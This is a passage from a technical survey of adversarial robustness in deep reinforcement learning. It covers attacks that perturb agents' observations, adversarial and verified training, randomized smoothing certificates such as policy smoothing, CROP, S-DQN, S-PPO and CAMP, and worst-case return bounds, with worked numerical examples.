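In principle, this shortcut does not weaken the attack if the agent is deterministic and has no memory. Two observations that lead to the same action have the same effect on the environment, so the attacker only needs to choose among the actions it can induce. In practice, the second step is a gradient search, which can fail to find an allowed observation that triggers the chosen action even when one exists. The argument also doesn't hold for agents with memory, since two observations may produce the same action now but change the agent's memory in different ways.

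### Perturbations linked across time

The usual budget limits the perturbation at each step separately, so an attacker may shift a sensor reading up by ε at one step and down by ε at the next. A slowly drifting sensor would not produce such a jump. A temporally coupled attack must also keep successive perturbations close together. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* treats training against such attacks as a game between the agent and the attacker.

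An unlinked attacker can make any attack that a linked attacker with the same budget can. An agent with a good worst-case return under the ordinary budget will therefore also do well against linked attacks. Training an agent against a few particular attackers doesn't guarantee this, because those attackers might not have used slow, persistent shifts.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study linked attacks in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost below a threshold. With p_t as the perturbation at step t, their attacker must satisfy

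‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖

The limit ε̄ grows after every perturbation, so the attack can change more at each step and may not stay linked for long. Suppose the budget and α are both 0.1, the limit is currently 0.02, and every perturbation has the full size of 0.1. The limit then rises by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.2 after 18 steps. Two perturbations within the budget can never differ by more than 0.2, so from then on the limit no longer restricts the attack.

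Xu and colleagues call their method adversarial training, but it estimates worst-case safety without an explicit attacker. Like WocaR-RL, it trains a critic on the worst action that an attacker could induce, here the one with the highest future cost. (The printed training target takes the minimum over the inducible actions, which would give the lowest cost and contradicts the definition of the operator, so it is probably a misprint.) Their set of inducible actions covers all perturbations within the budget, linked or not, so the estimate is stricter than linked attacks alone would require.

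TCRL has two further terms, one to discourage correlation between successive rewards and one to keep rewards unpredictable. Both are meant to stop an attacker from learning the reward function from past data, so they wouldn't hinder an attacker who already knows it. In the most favourable comparison across four tasks, Xu and colleagues report safety costs under linked attacks 190 times lower than those of existing methods.

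### Controlling the strength of the attack

If strong attacks destroy the learning signal and the agent learns nothing from weak ones, the attack's strength should depend on the situation. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. In open country, neighbouring positions lead to similar outcomes, so an attacker can hide most of the agent's information without making the task impossible. On the bridge, the agent cannot succeed under the same attack, however long it trains.

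They call an attack α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, an agent that adapts perfectly to the attack can still achieve

value under the attack ≥ worst value + α × (normal value − worst value)

The worst value is the value a perfectly adapted agent would get against the strongest attacker. If the normal value is 100, the worst value is 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must still allow an agent to achieve a value of at least 68.

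The choice of α also determines when a detour is worthwhile. If the attacker always goes as far as this condition allows, each option is worth α times its normal value plus (1 − α) times its worst value. A safer route is then better if its gain in worst value exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss in normal value. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that lowers the normal value by 10 must raise the worst value by more than 15. At α = 0.3, a gain of about 4.3 would be enough.

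In practice, the method takes the direction of each perturbation from a gradient attack and adapts only its size. A critic estimates the return for a given state and perturbation size. The training program tries 40 sizes, finds the largest that meets the condition, and then draws the actual size at random, usually below that value. Nobody can compute the returns of a perfectly adapted agent, so the critic evaluates a slowly updated copy of the current agent. The condition therefore helps set the perturbation size but no longer guarantees that the task stays solvable.

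Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, with an ℓ2 budget and three training seeds. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well against attacks of that strength and worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader robustness. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 had higher returns than the randomly trained agents at every strength tested and without an attack. All the agents had learned to run before the attacks began, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether adaptive strength would prevent a collapse early in training. The main tests also used the same kind of gradient attack as the training, and Schott and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

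Andam and colleagues estimate the effect of an attack without carrying one out. Their method, Advis (adversarial importance sampling), collects ordinary episodes and gives more weight to those that an attack would make more likely. The weight of an episode is a product over its steps:

weight = Π (worst-case probability of the action taken)/(its probability when the agent took it)

As in RADIAL, the worst-case probability is the lowest that the bounds allow for a good action and the highest for a bad one. The weighted average of the episodes' returns then estimates the return under attack, and the training loss penalises either a low estimate or one far from the natural return. Advis is closer to verified training than to adversarial training because its loss depends on guaranteed bounds and training uses no altered observations.

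Products of many ratios quickly become very large or very small. In the earlier RADIAL example, the ratio was 0.535 for a good action and 1.455 for a bad one. Ten good actions in a row give a weight of about 0.002, and ten bad ones give about 42, so a few episodes can dominate the average. Andam and colleagues limit this by raising the perturbation budget gradually, using short stretches of each episode and capping large weights.

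They describe their estimates of worst-case performance as unbiased, or at least as approaching the right value with enough data. This claim is too strong, because the worst-case probabilities need not add to 1. Suppose an agent picks each of three actions with probability 1/3, their returns are 10, 9 and 9, and the bounds allow each probability to range from 0.2 to 0.5. The construction assigns 0.2 to the best action and 0.5 to each of the others, a total of 1.2. The estimated worst-case return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 11, which is more than any action earns. Dividing by the total weight, as some of their estimators do, gives 9.17, which is close to the true minimum of 9.2.

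### Robust against which attacker?

The 2021 rerun of naive adversarial training shows how specific its benefit can be. Zhang and colleagues tested the Hopper agents with several attacks, including the value-guided attack used in training.

| Attack on Hopper | Return of ordinary PPO | Return after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value-guided attack | 1,464 | 2,681 |
| Largest change in action | 1,410 | 1,395 |
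| Attack with its own learned action values | 794 | 1,219 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 291 |

The trained agent appeared robust when tested with the value-guided attack used in training, keeping almost all of its natural return of 2,755. But it earned less than half the return of an agent with no adversarial training when both faced a learned adversary.

A stronger training attacker makes such surprises less likely but doesn't rule them out. ATLA trains one attacker network alongside the agent, and a new attacker trained against the finished agent may find weaknesses that the first one missed. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 new attackers against each agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, after finding that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often work badly against another.

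Adversarial training therefore produces an agent with measured robustness to particular attackers, but it does not guarantee a lower bound on the agent's worst-case return.

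## Training policies for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can guarantee an agent a minimum total reward without computing bounds on its network's outputs. The agent adds random noise to every observation before it acts. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy observations have almost the same distribution with and without an attack, so the attack can't change the total reward much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version for image classifiers in 2019. An agent usually needs special training to perform well despite the noise.

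### The policy smoothing theorem

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to agents that act over many steps. At each step, their agent draws fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every entry of the observation and feeds the noisy observation to its ordinary policy. Suppose that without an attack the return reaches some threshold with probability at least p. Under any attack of total ℓ2 size at most B, the agent still reaches the threshold with probability at least

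Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. An attack of total size σ lowers this to 1.33, which leaves a probability of at least 0.91. An attack of size 2σ leaves at least 0.63, and one of size 3σ leaves at least 0.25.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the environment, so it applies to networks far too large for the bounds used in verified training. Developers only have to estimate p by running the noisy agent many times without an attack.

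The bound is also the best possible without further assumptions. For example, suppose an agent wins a one-step game if the first number in its noisy observation is below a cutoff 2.33σ above the true value. The agent wins with probability 0.99. An attacker who raises that number by σ reduces the probability to 0.91, which matches the bound.

### Attackers who adapt

The proof for image classifiers compares two normal distributions that differ only in their centre, one for the noisy original image and one for the noisy altered image. This comparison can fail over an episode because the attacker can adapt to the noise. Suppose the noise makes a car's position look too far to the right, so the car steers left. The attacker sees this and learns something about the noise. It can save its budget if the car is already heading off the road and use it otherwise. Its next perturbation then depends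 on the earlier noise, so the noisy observations of the whole episode no longer follow a normal distribution with a shifted centre.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula still holds. They first show that randomizing does not help an attacker, and then that no adaptive attacker can guarantee itself a better result than an attacker that uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

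Adapting to earlier noise doesn't help the attacker. The harm an attack can do depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the noisy observations are with and without the attack. Each step adds a normal variable to the logarithm of this ratio, with variance equal to the squared size of that step's perturbation divided by σ². The attacker may choose each size after seeing the earlier noise, but the squares must add up to at most B². If the attacker uses the whole budget, the total follows a normal distribution with variance B²/σ², however the budget is divided among the steps. A single fixed change of size B gives the same distribution, so the classifier's bound also applies to adaptive attacks.

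### One budget for the whole episode

B limits the ℓ2 norm of all the changes in an episode, taken together as one vector. An attacker who can change each observation by up to ε in ℓ2 norm can therefore reach a total norm of ε√H over H steps.

This makes a large difference for games. A change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame has an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or about 0.33. The same change in each of 1,000 frames has a total size of about 10.4. To keep the guarantee of 0.91 against it, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of 10.4 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which would hide the game completely. With σ = 0.1, the guarantee of 0.91 covers only about a hundredth of 1/255 per pixel. (These figures count each frame once. If the attacker could alter all four frames afresh in every observation, the total would double to 20.8.)

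The guarantee also covers attacks that would exceed a per-step budget. An attacker with a total budget of 10.4 could use all of it on one frame and change every pixel by about 32/255. The guarantee is therefore more conservative than necessary for a developer who only cares about small changes at every step.

Kumar and colleagues tested DQN agents that had also trained with noise. One test used a version of Pong that ended after the first point, typically after about 100 steps. The smoothed agent's certified return, computed from 10,000 episodes with 95% confidence, was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The same was true for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps.

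The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The theorem allows for an environment in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, whereas each point in Pong is nearly independent of the previous one. An attacker who needs a perturbation of size b to win one point needs a total of about √21 × b, or 4.6b, to win 21. Covering this larger total requires more noise, but the agent doesn't tolerate more noise in a longer game.

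### Bounds from the distribution of returns

The theorem covers one threshold at a time, and there are several ways to turn it into a statement about the return as a whole. In CROP, Wu and colleagues use what they call global smoothing, which treats the whole episode as a single function of all the perturbations. Their attacker has a per-step budget ε, so B = ε√H. One of their bounds is on the expected return under attack:

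expected return ≥ expected return without attack − √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H/σ

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. This bound is loose because it uses only the range of returns and their mean. (The constant √(2/π) is also twice as large as it needs to be.)

A second bound is that the median return under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) percentile of the return without an attack. When the total attack size ε√H equals σ, this is the 16th percentile. Wu and colleagues treat the perturbations as a fixed list, which leaves out attackers who adapt. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues leads to the same percentile formula for adaptive attackers, so the bound still holds.

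Kumar and colleagues bound the expected return more tightly by applying their theorem at every threshold x. For nonnegative returns, the expected return is the area under the curve of P(return ≥ x), and the theorem gives a lower bound for each point on this curve.

Suppose an agent's noisy, unattacked return is 100 in 90% of episodes, 50 in 9% and 0 in 1%, where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest possible returns. Its mean return is 94.5. An attack of size σ can lower the probability of earning at least 50 from 0.99 to no less than 0.908, and the probability of earning 100 from 0.90 to no less than 0.611. The expected return under attack is therefore at least 50 × 0.908 + 50 × 0.611 = 75.9.

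| Total attack size | Mean, from the range of returns | Mean, from the whole distribution | Median, from percentiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5σ | 54.6 | 87.4 | 100 |
| σ | 14.7 | 75.9 | 100 |
| 2σ | 0 | 43.2 | 50 |
| 3σ | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |

The median bound is often the highest, but it is a weaker guarantee against rare disasters, because an agent can have a median reward of 100 and still fail in almost half of its episodes.

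Sampling error lowers these limits further. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for the whole curve subtracts about 0.014 from every probability. A measured 0.99 becomes 0.976, which lowers the guarantee against an attack of size σ from 0.91 to 0.84.

A developer may also want a guarantee that gives bad episodes extra weight. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify the exponential utility of the return X,

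(1/β) × log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0

For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises unpredictable returns. The agent above has a utility of 75.1 at β = −0.05, well below its mean of 94.5, mostly because of the 1% of episodes with no reward.

Their method extends ReCePS, a 2024 framework by Mu and colleagues. It replaces the set of possible perturbations with a larger set of probability distributions close to the unattacked one, which turns the search for the worst case into a convex optimization problem. For ℓ2 attacks, the distribution bound of Kumar and colleagues already gives a guarantee on any utility that rises with the return, because it bounds the whole distribution of returns at once. In the example, an attack of size σ leaves an exponential utility of at least 42.3. The newer method's main theoretical gain is therefore that it also handles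 attack budgets in other norms.

### Certifying single actions and searching over them

CROP can also certify an agent's action in a single state. Wu and colleagues average the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, the action can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

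r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where q₁ and q₂ are the highest and second-highest averages, rescaled so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. This r is the certified radius of the state. More noise increases the factor σ, but it also tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the agent and the game.

The radius also depends strongly on the range of Q-values. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with σ = 0.1 and average Q-values of 3 and −3 for the top two actions, computed from 100 noisy copies of the observation. The radius is 0.007 if the Q-values range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from a sample of states, and Sun and colleagues warn that too narrow an estimate would make the radius too large. However, CROP clips the Q-values to the estimated range before averaging, so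 the certificate is valid for the agent with clipped values, though clipping could change how well it plays.

Certified radii can also be used to bound the return. If the environment is deterministic and the per-step budget is smaller than the radius at every step of an episode, the attacker cannot change the episode. For larger budgets, Wu and colleagues compute a series of radii for each state. If the budget is below the first radius, the agent can only take the best action; if it is below the second, the agent can only take one of the best two, and so on. Their local smoothing algorithm builds a tree of all the episodes that these possible actions could produce and uses the lowest return in the tree as the bound.

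Suppose an agent earns a return of 10 over three steps, and its actions have certified radii of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. For any perturbation budget below 0.01, its return is certain to be 10. At a budget of 0.02, the second action could change. If the other branch leads to a return of 6 and all its later actions are stable at that budget, the certified return is 6.

This method has no factor of √H, since it checks the per-step budget directly. But it requires a deterministic environment that the developer can replay, and the tree can grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 30 steps produce about a billion episodes. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by pruning branches and reusing results for repeated states.

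CROP certified agents from nine training methods without retraining them for the noise. RADIAL had the largest certified radii on Freeway, and SA-DQN trained with a convex relaxation had the largest on Pong. Freeway agents trained with these two methods tolerated noise up to σ = 1 and became more robust with it. On Pong, a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all the methods. The tree search gave useful bounds there only for small noise and small budgets. Some agents earned the same return under a PGD attack but had very different certificates.

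### Training an agent to play through noise

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, describe Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to observations during training, as the standard way to prepare a policy for smoothing. They recommend training with the same amount of noise that the finished agent will use, because a mismatch lowers the return.

Noise can badly hurt a DQN's performance if the agent has not trained with it. When Sun and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 only at test time, an ordinary agent that had won Pong by 21 points lost by 20.8, even without an attack. Training directly on noisy frames didn't solve this in their experiments. When they removed the denoiser from their own method, the agent lost every Pong game by 21 points, scored 0 on Freeway and reached only 960 on RoadRunner. These results don't show that Gaussian augmentation always fails, because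 they trained for only 300,000 frames and less noise would have made the task easier.

S-DQN keeps a trained Q-network and puts a denoising network in front of it. The training loss combines the squared difference between the denoiser's output and the clean frame with the usual Q-learning error, which is computed with the denoised frame for the current Q-value and the clean next frame for the target. The Q-learning error encourages the denoiser to preserve details that affect the agent's choice of action, such as the position of a small ball. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and the Q-network together form one policy.

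The finished agent makes several noisy copies of each observation, runs the network on each to get an action, and takes the action with the most votes. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so a certified radius no longer depends on the range of the Q-values. The table shows natural returns, with σ = 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Ordinary DQN with noise at test time only | S-DQN | S-DQN built on a RADIAL agent |
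| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 22.2 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| RoadRunner | 48,320 | 29,640 | 47,480 | about 39,400 |

S-DQN recovers almost all of the return lost to noise. The lower RoadRunner score of the last version comes from its RADIAL base agent, which scores 39,620 by itself. Too much noise still lowers the natural return. On RoadRunner, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced S-DQN's natural return from 47,480 to 16,860. On Freeway, raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 reduced the natural return from 34.0 to 26.4 but raised the return under a strong attack from 6.6 to 20.2.

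Attacks on smoothed agents must account for the noise. Sun and colleagues add fresh noise at each step of PGD so that the attack's gradients resemble the smoothed agent's. On Freeway, S-DQN scored 32.0 under ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but 6.6 under the adapted attack.

S-DQN's certified radii are small, but they are close to the maximum its test could give. With 100 noisy copies and the confidence level Sun and colleagues chose, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.16σ, which is 0.116 on Pong and Freeway. The version built on RADIAL averaged 0.104 on Pong and 0.113 on Freeway. More copies would raise this maximum. In an 84 × 84 frame, a radius of 0.104 corresponds to changing every pixel by about a third of 1/255.

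### Certified returns for S-DQN and S-PPO

Sun and colleagues also certify total reward with the percentile method, using 1,000 episodes for each agent. On full games of Pong, S-DQN's certified return was 18 points for a per-step ℓ2 budget of 0.001 and 14 points for 0.005. This is a clear advance on the useless certificate for full Pong in 2021, but the budgets are tiny. Over 2,500 steps, a per-step budget of 0.005 gives a total ℓ2 norm of 0.25, which is less than that of a 1/255 change to every pixel of a single frame.

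Some of the RoadRunner results are not valid certificates at the stated confidence. At the largest budget, the total is again 0.25, but σ is only 0.05, so the attack has size 5σ. The bound on the median then requires a return that the unattacked agent falls below in only about three of ten million episodes. A sample of 1,000 episodes is too small to estimate that return, and the reported figure of 18,001 is probably close to the lowest return in the sample. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the percentile method can bound the median only for attacks up to about 2.75σ. The attacks at the two smallest budgets, where the reported RoadRunner figures are 32,215 and 25,097, are within this limit.

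Another difference is that the certified agent draws noise once per step, whereas the agent that Sun and colleagues attacked takes a vote over several noisy copies of the observation. In Pong, the natural return was 18.2 with one copy, 20.4 with five and 21.0 with 100. The certificate doesn't simply carry over to the agent that votes, because the attacker's change appears in every copy. When the theorem is applied to 100 copies together, the total ℓ2 size of the change is ten times as large.

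PPO agents tolerate noise better than DQNs, so S-PPO needs no denoiser. At each step, the network processes several noisy copies of the observation and outputs a mean and standard deviation for each component of the action. For each component, S-PPO takes the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations. It then trains this smoothed policy directly with the usual PPO loss.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Ordinary PPO with noise at test time only | S-PPO |
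| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 4,301 | 3,582 | 4,552 |
| Hopper | 3,321 | 3,211 | 3,583 |
| Humanoid | 4,913 | 4,875 | 6,956 |
| Ant | 6,141 | 6,106 | 5,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 | 5,272 | 5,140 |

S-PPO's natural return was higher than ordinary PPO's on three robots and 4% to 8% lower on the other two. For Walker2d and Hopper, Sun and colleagues trained each kind of agent 15 times and reported a median agent, so those results are more reliable than a comparison of single runs.

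For continuous actions, smoothing gives an interval for the median action instead of a certified radius. With a perturbation of ℓ2 norm σ/2, the median action lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the actions that noise alone produces. Training can narrow this interval by making the network respond less to noise.

Combining S-PPO with the SA-PPO penalty gave the best certified returns on Hopper. At a per-step ℓ2 budget of 0.01, the combined agent had a certified return of 2,661, compared with 1,206 for S-PPO alone and 895 for ordinary PPO with noise added at test time. Its natural return was 2,894, about 13% below that of ordinary PPO. The ℓ∞ attacks in the same paper could change each of the 11 values in Hopper's observation by up to 0.075, which allows a total change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.25, or about 25 times the certified budget.

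### Training for a larger certified radius

S-DQN and S-PPO train agents to earn reward despite noise, but their losses don't include the certificate. CAMP (certified-radius-maximizing policy) adds a term meant to enlarge it. Wang and colleagues start from a bound that depends only on the mean return and the range of possible returns. For the invented agent with a mean of 94.5, this bound guarantees an expected return of at least 72.5 under an attack of size σ. It can never exceed the bound from the whole distribution, which is 75.9 here, but it is simpler and shows that an agent can increase its certified return by choosing good actions more reliably under noise.

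CAMP encourages this by widening the gap between the two highest Q-values on a noisy observation. The robustness loss is

λ × max(0, η − [Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂)])

where a₁ and a₂ are the best and second-best actions according to the network, and η is the desired gap. SA-DQN has a similar hinge loss, but it considers the worst allowed perturbation instead of random noise.

Wang and colleagues found that adding this term to ordinary Q-learning led the network to overestimate its Q-values and made training unstable. They therefore train two networks, much as RS-DQN does. A reference network learns the values of actions from noisy observations with the ordinary loss. The primary network imitates the reference network's preferences and also minimises the robustness loss. The robustness loss should apply only when the reference network agrees that a₁ is better than a₂, so that training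 doesn't reinforce a wrong choice. (The printed formula makes this comparison with the primary network's own Q-values, which would always agree, so it is probably a misprint.)

The trained agent's certificate comes from the distribution bound of Kumar and colleagues, so approximations in CAMP's training loss don't affect the guarantee. Wang and colleagues report certified expected returns up to twice those of their baselines. The method applies only to agents with a small set of discrete actions.

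Avoiding very bad episodes can also improve a certificate. Suppose one agent earns 100 in 90% of noisy episodes and nothing in the rest, while another always earns 80. The first has a higher mean return of 90, but under an attack of size σ, its expected return is only guaranteed to be at least 61, while the second agent still earns 80.

This may explain why risk-averse training helps in the experiments of Li, Panda and Xiang. Their agents trained to maximise the exponential utility generally had higher certified returns than agents trained to maximise the mean return, especially at large perturbation budgets. The advantage held even when they certified the ordinary expected return. They call their work the first effort to improve such certificates and not just derive them, although S-DQN, S-PPO and CAMP had already improved them. With too much risk aversion, the agents became so cautious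 that their certified returns fell.

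## Proving something about a finished agent

The guarantee for a smoothed agent comes from a large sample of noisy episodes. For an agent that acts without added noise, a proof usually starts from bounds on the network's outputs, and how much it can establish depends on what the developer knows about the environment.

### Three kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that, in a given state, no allowed observation makes the agent choose a different action. Proving it requires no assumptions about the environment, but the proof doesn't show what happens after the action.

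A claim about return might be that no attack within the budget can push the total reward below 18 from a given starting state. Proving this from output bounds requires an environment where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Randomized smoothing doesn't have this requirement, but its lower bound on the return holds only with a stated confidence.

The broadest claim is about the closed loop, in which the agent and its environment act on each other. It covers every state in a region, for example that a system starting anywhere in the region never leaves it. Proving it requires equations for the environment's dynamics and limits on how far the real system can depart from them. The claim is only about safety, so a robot that never moves could satisfy it and earn no reward.

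| Claim | What it needs from the environment | After verified training | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action in this state cannot change | Nothing | Proven for 48% to 100% of steps by DQNs on four Atari games | Proven for no steps on the same games, using fast bounds |
| The return from this start has a lower limit | Repeatable responses, or many sample episodes for smoothing | Exact if every step is certified, otherwise a search that is feasible only for short episodes | Smoothing can give a statistical limit if the agent tolerates noise |
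| The closed loop stays safe from every state in a region | Equations for the dynamics and limits on the disturbances | Possible in principle, and tight bounds make it easier | Achieved for control systems by a separate verifier |

Continuous actions nearly always shift a little under attack, so Zhang and colleagues instead bound how far they can move. On a scale from −1 to 1, the bounds for an ordinary DDPG agent usually spanned close to the full width of 2, so they ruled out almost nothing. The bounds for SA-DDPG were a few times tighter. Turning such bounds into a claim about reward requires knowing how the reward and the next state respond to a slightly different action. Zhang and colleagues consider this hard for all but the simplest environments, such as balancing an inverted pendulum.

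### Counting certified actions

The action certification rate (ACR) is the share of steps in test episodes at which output bounds prove that the agent's action cannot change.

In a test, the developer knows the true state and checks that the agent's action stays the same for all observations around it. A deployed agent sees only an observation that may already be altered, but it can run the same check around that observation. The true state lies within the attack budget ε of the observation, so a successful check proves that the agent is taking the action it would have taken on the true state. The check is harder to pass during deployment because it can cover points up to 2ε from the true state.

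The table shows results for a budget of 1/255. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Oikarinen and colleagues. The "greedy worst case", explained below, is a rough estimate of the worst-case return.

| Game and agent | Natural return | Return under PGD | Greedy worst case | ACR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, SA-DQN trained by gradient search | 21.0 | 21.0 | not reported | 0 |
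| Pong, SA-DQN trained on bounds | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.894 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN trained on bounds | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 0.998 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN trained on bounds | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 0.976 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 | 0.981 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN trained on bounds | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
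| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |

A rate of zero may only mean that the bounds are too loose, as the first two Pong agents showed. The rate can also vary with the episodes tested. For SA-DQN trained on bounds, Zhang and colleagues report 0.984 on BankHeist, compared with 0.976 in the table, and 0.475 on RoadRunner, compared with 0.602.

Certifying every action of an episode in a deterministic environment fixes the episode's return exactly, as with CROP's radii. Zhang and colleagues did this on Pong with the SA-DQN agent trained on bounds. They note that the guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested, and that nobody can enumerate all the others.

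Sampling can partly fill this gap. The Pong agent won all 50 test episodes by 21 points, with every action certified. If the starts were independent random draws, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 94.2% of episodes from the same distribution are also certified throughout and won by 21. In the remaining 5.8%, the worst result is a loss by 21. The expected return under any attack within the budget is therefore at least 0.942 × 21 − 0.058 × 21, or about 18.6. This argument also works in a random environment, provided the attacker can influence events only through the agent's actions.

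Certifying almost every step is much less useful than certifying all of them. At a certification rate of 0.976, an episode of 1,000 steps has 24 steps at which the proof leaves more than one action possible. A different action at any of these steps may lead to states that nobody has checked. If these steps occur at random, the first comes after about 42 steps on average, and only the rewards before it are certain.

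With two possible actions at each of the 24 open steps, there are 2^24, or about 17 million, episodes to examine, and more if the new episodes contain open steps of their own. (The appendix by Zhang and colleagues gives this count as n^m for n open steps with m possible actions each, but the correct formula is m^n. Here n^m would give only 576.)

The rate also weights every step equally, but Oikarinen and colleagues note that changing a single early action can send the agent down an entirely different path. Conversely, an open step is harmless if the possible actions are equally good. RADIAL is designed to tolerate such steps, which may be why its Pong agent has a lower rate than SA-DQN's but the same greedy worst case.

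The rate also doesn't measure whether the certified actions are good. An agent that always pressed the same button would score 1.000. Something similar may have happened when Oikarinen and colleagues raised the safety margin in RADIAL's loss from half of the difference in Q-values to three quarters. The RoadRunner agent then earned 4,870 both without an attack and under PGD attacks of up to 5/255. This is about a ninth of the default agent's return without an attack, and they suspect that the policy had collapsed to a simple one.

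### Searching the episodes an attacker could cause

When the bounds leave more than one action possible at some steps, a developer can still look for the worst episode. As in WocaR-RL, the bounds give a set of actions at each step that includes every action an attacker could induce. Oikarinen and colleagues define the absolute worst-case reward as the lowest return over all the episodes these actions can produce.

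If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, the absolute worst-case reward, like the result of CROP's tree search, is a lower bound on the worst-case return. In a random environment, each branch of the search would cover only one of several possible outcomes, so the search's minimum would not bound the return under the others.

The search takes exponential time, so Oikarinen and colleagues also propose the greedy worst-case reward. This procedure follows only the action with the lowest Q-value in the set at each step. It needs a single pass through the episode, so its running time grows linearly with the episode's length.

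However, the greedy procedure can miss the worst episode. Suppose an attacker can make an agent go left, with a Q-value of 10, or right, with a Q-value of 8. On the right, the agent's later actions are all certified and it earns 8. On the left, a second attack can make it earn nothing. The greedy procedure goes right and reports 8, whereas the exhaustive search finds 0. The Q-value of 10 is misleading because it estimates the return if the agent acts normally after going left. A critic trained on worst-attack values, like the one in WocaR-RL, would rank the two actions better if its estimates were accurate.

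The greedy result can also be too low if it takes an action that the loose bounds allow but no real observation would cause. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case return. It is guaranteed only to be at least as high as the absolute worst-case reward, because the exhaustive search includes the greedy episode.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy and exhaustive measures on the first 80 steps of Freeway, a game in which a chicken scores a point for each road it crosses. Both measured how often the agent was sure to score its first point. The results agreed at three of the five perturbation budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy result was too high in the other three. This is encouraging for a short task with one possible point, but the same check would be infeasible on a complete game of RoadRunner.

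The RoadRunner results show why a developer should look at several measures together. SA-DQN earned 44,300 under PGD, yet its greedy worst case was 0 and about 40% of its steps were open. Either the agent has a weakness that PGD missed, or the bounds allow actions that no attacker could induce. These figures can't settle which. For RADIAL-DQN, the return under PGD and the greedy worst case are both close to the natural return, and only 0.6% of steps are open, so there is much less room for an undiscovered failure. (Its greedy worst case is slightly higher than its natural return, but the difference is within the sampling error of 20 episodes.)

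For an ordinarily trained agent, the greedy measure can be almost meaningless. An ordinary A3C agent won Pong by 21 points under PGD at 1/255 but had a greedy worst case of −21. When the bounds are too loose to rule out any action, the procedure makes the agent take the action it rates lowest at every step.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Certification can show that an action is vulnerable to attack, but the agent must still choose an action. Everett and colleagues designed CARRL (certified adversarial robustness for deep reinforcement learning), the method behind their collision-avoidance agent, to make that choice. CARRL doesn't change training, and it picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value over all true states consistent with the observation.

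For example, suppose action A has a Q-value of 0.9 at the observed state, but bounds of 0.2 and 1.0 over the possible true states. Action B has a Q-value of 0.55, with bounds of 0.5 and 0.6. An ordinary DQN takes A, whereas CARRL takes B because its lower bound is higher.

CARRL also provides a certificate for its choice:

Q(s, best action) − Q(s, chosen action) ≤ highest upper bound of any action − lower bound of the chosen action

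Here s is the unknown true state. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so action B's Q-value is at most 0.5 below that of the best action. Unlike an action certificate, this bound can hold even if the attack changes the agent's choice.

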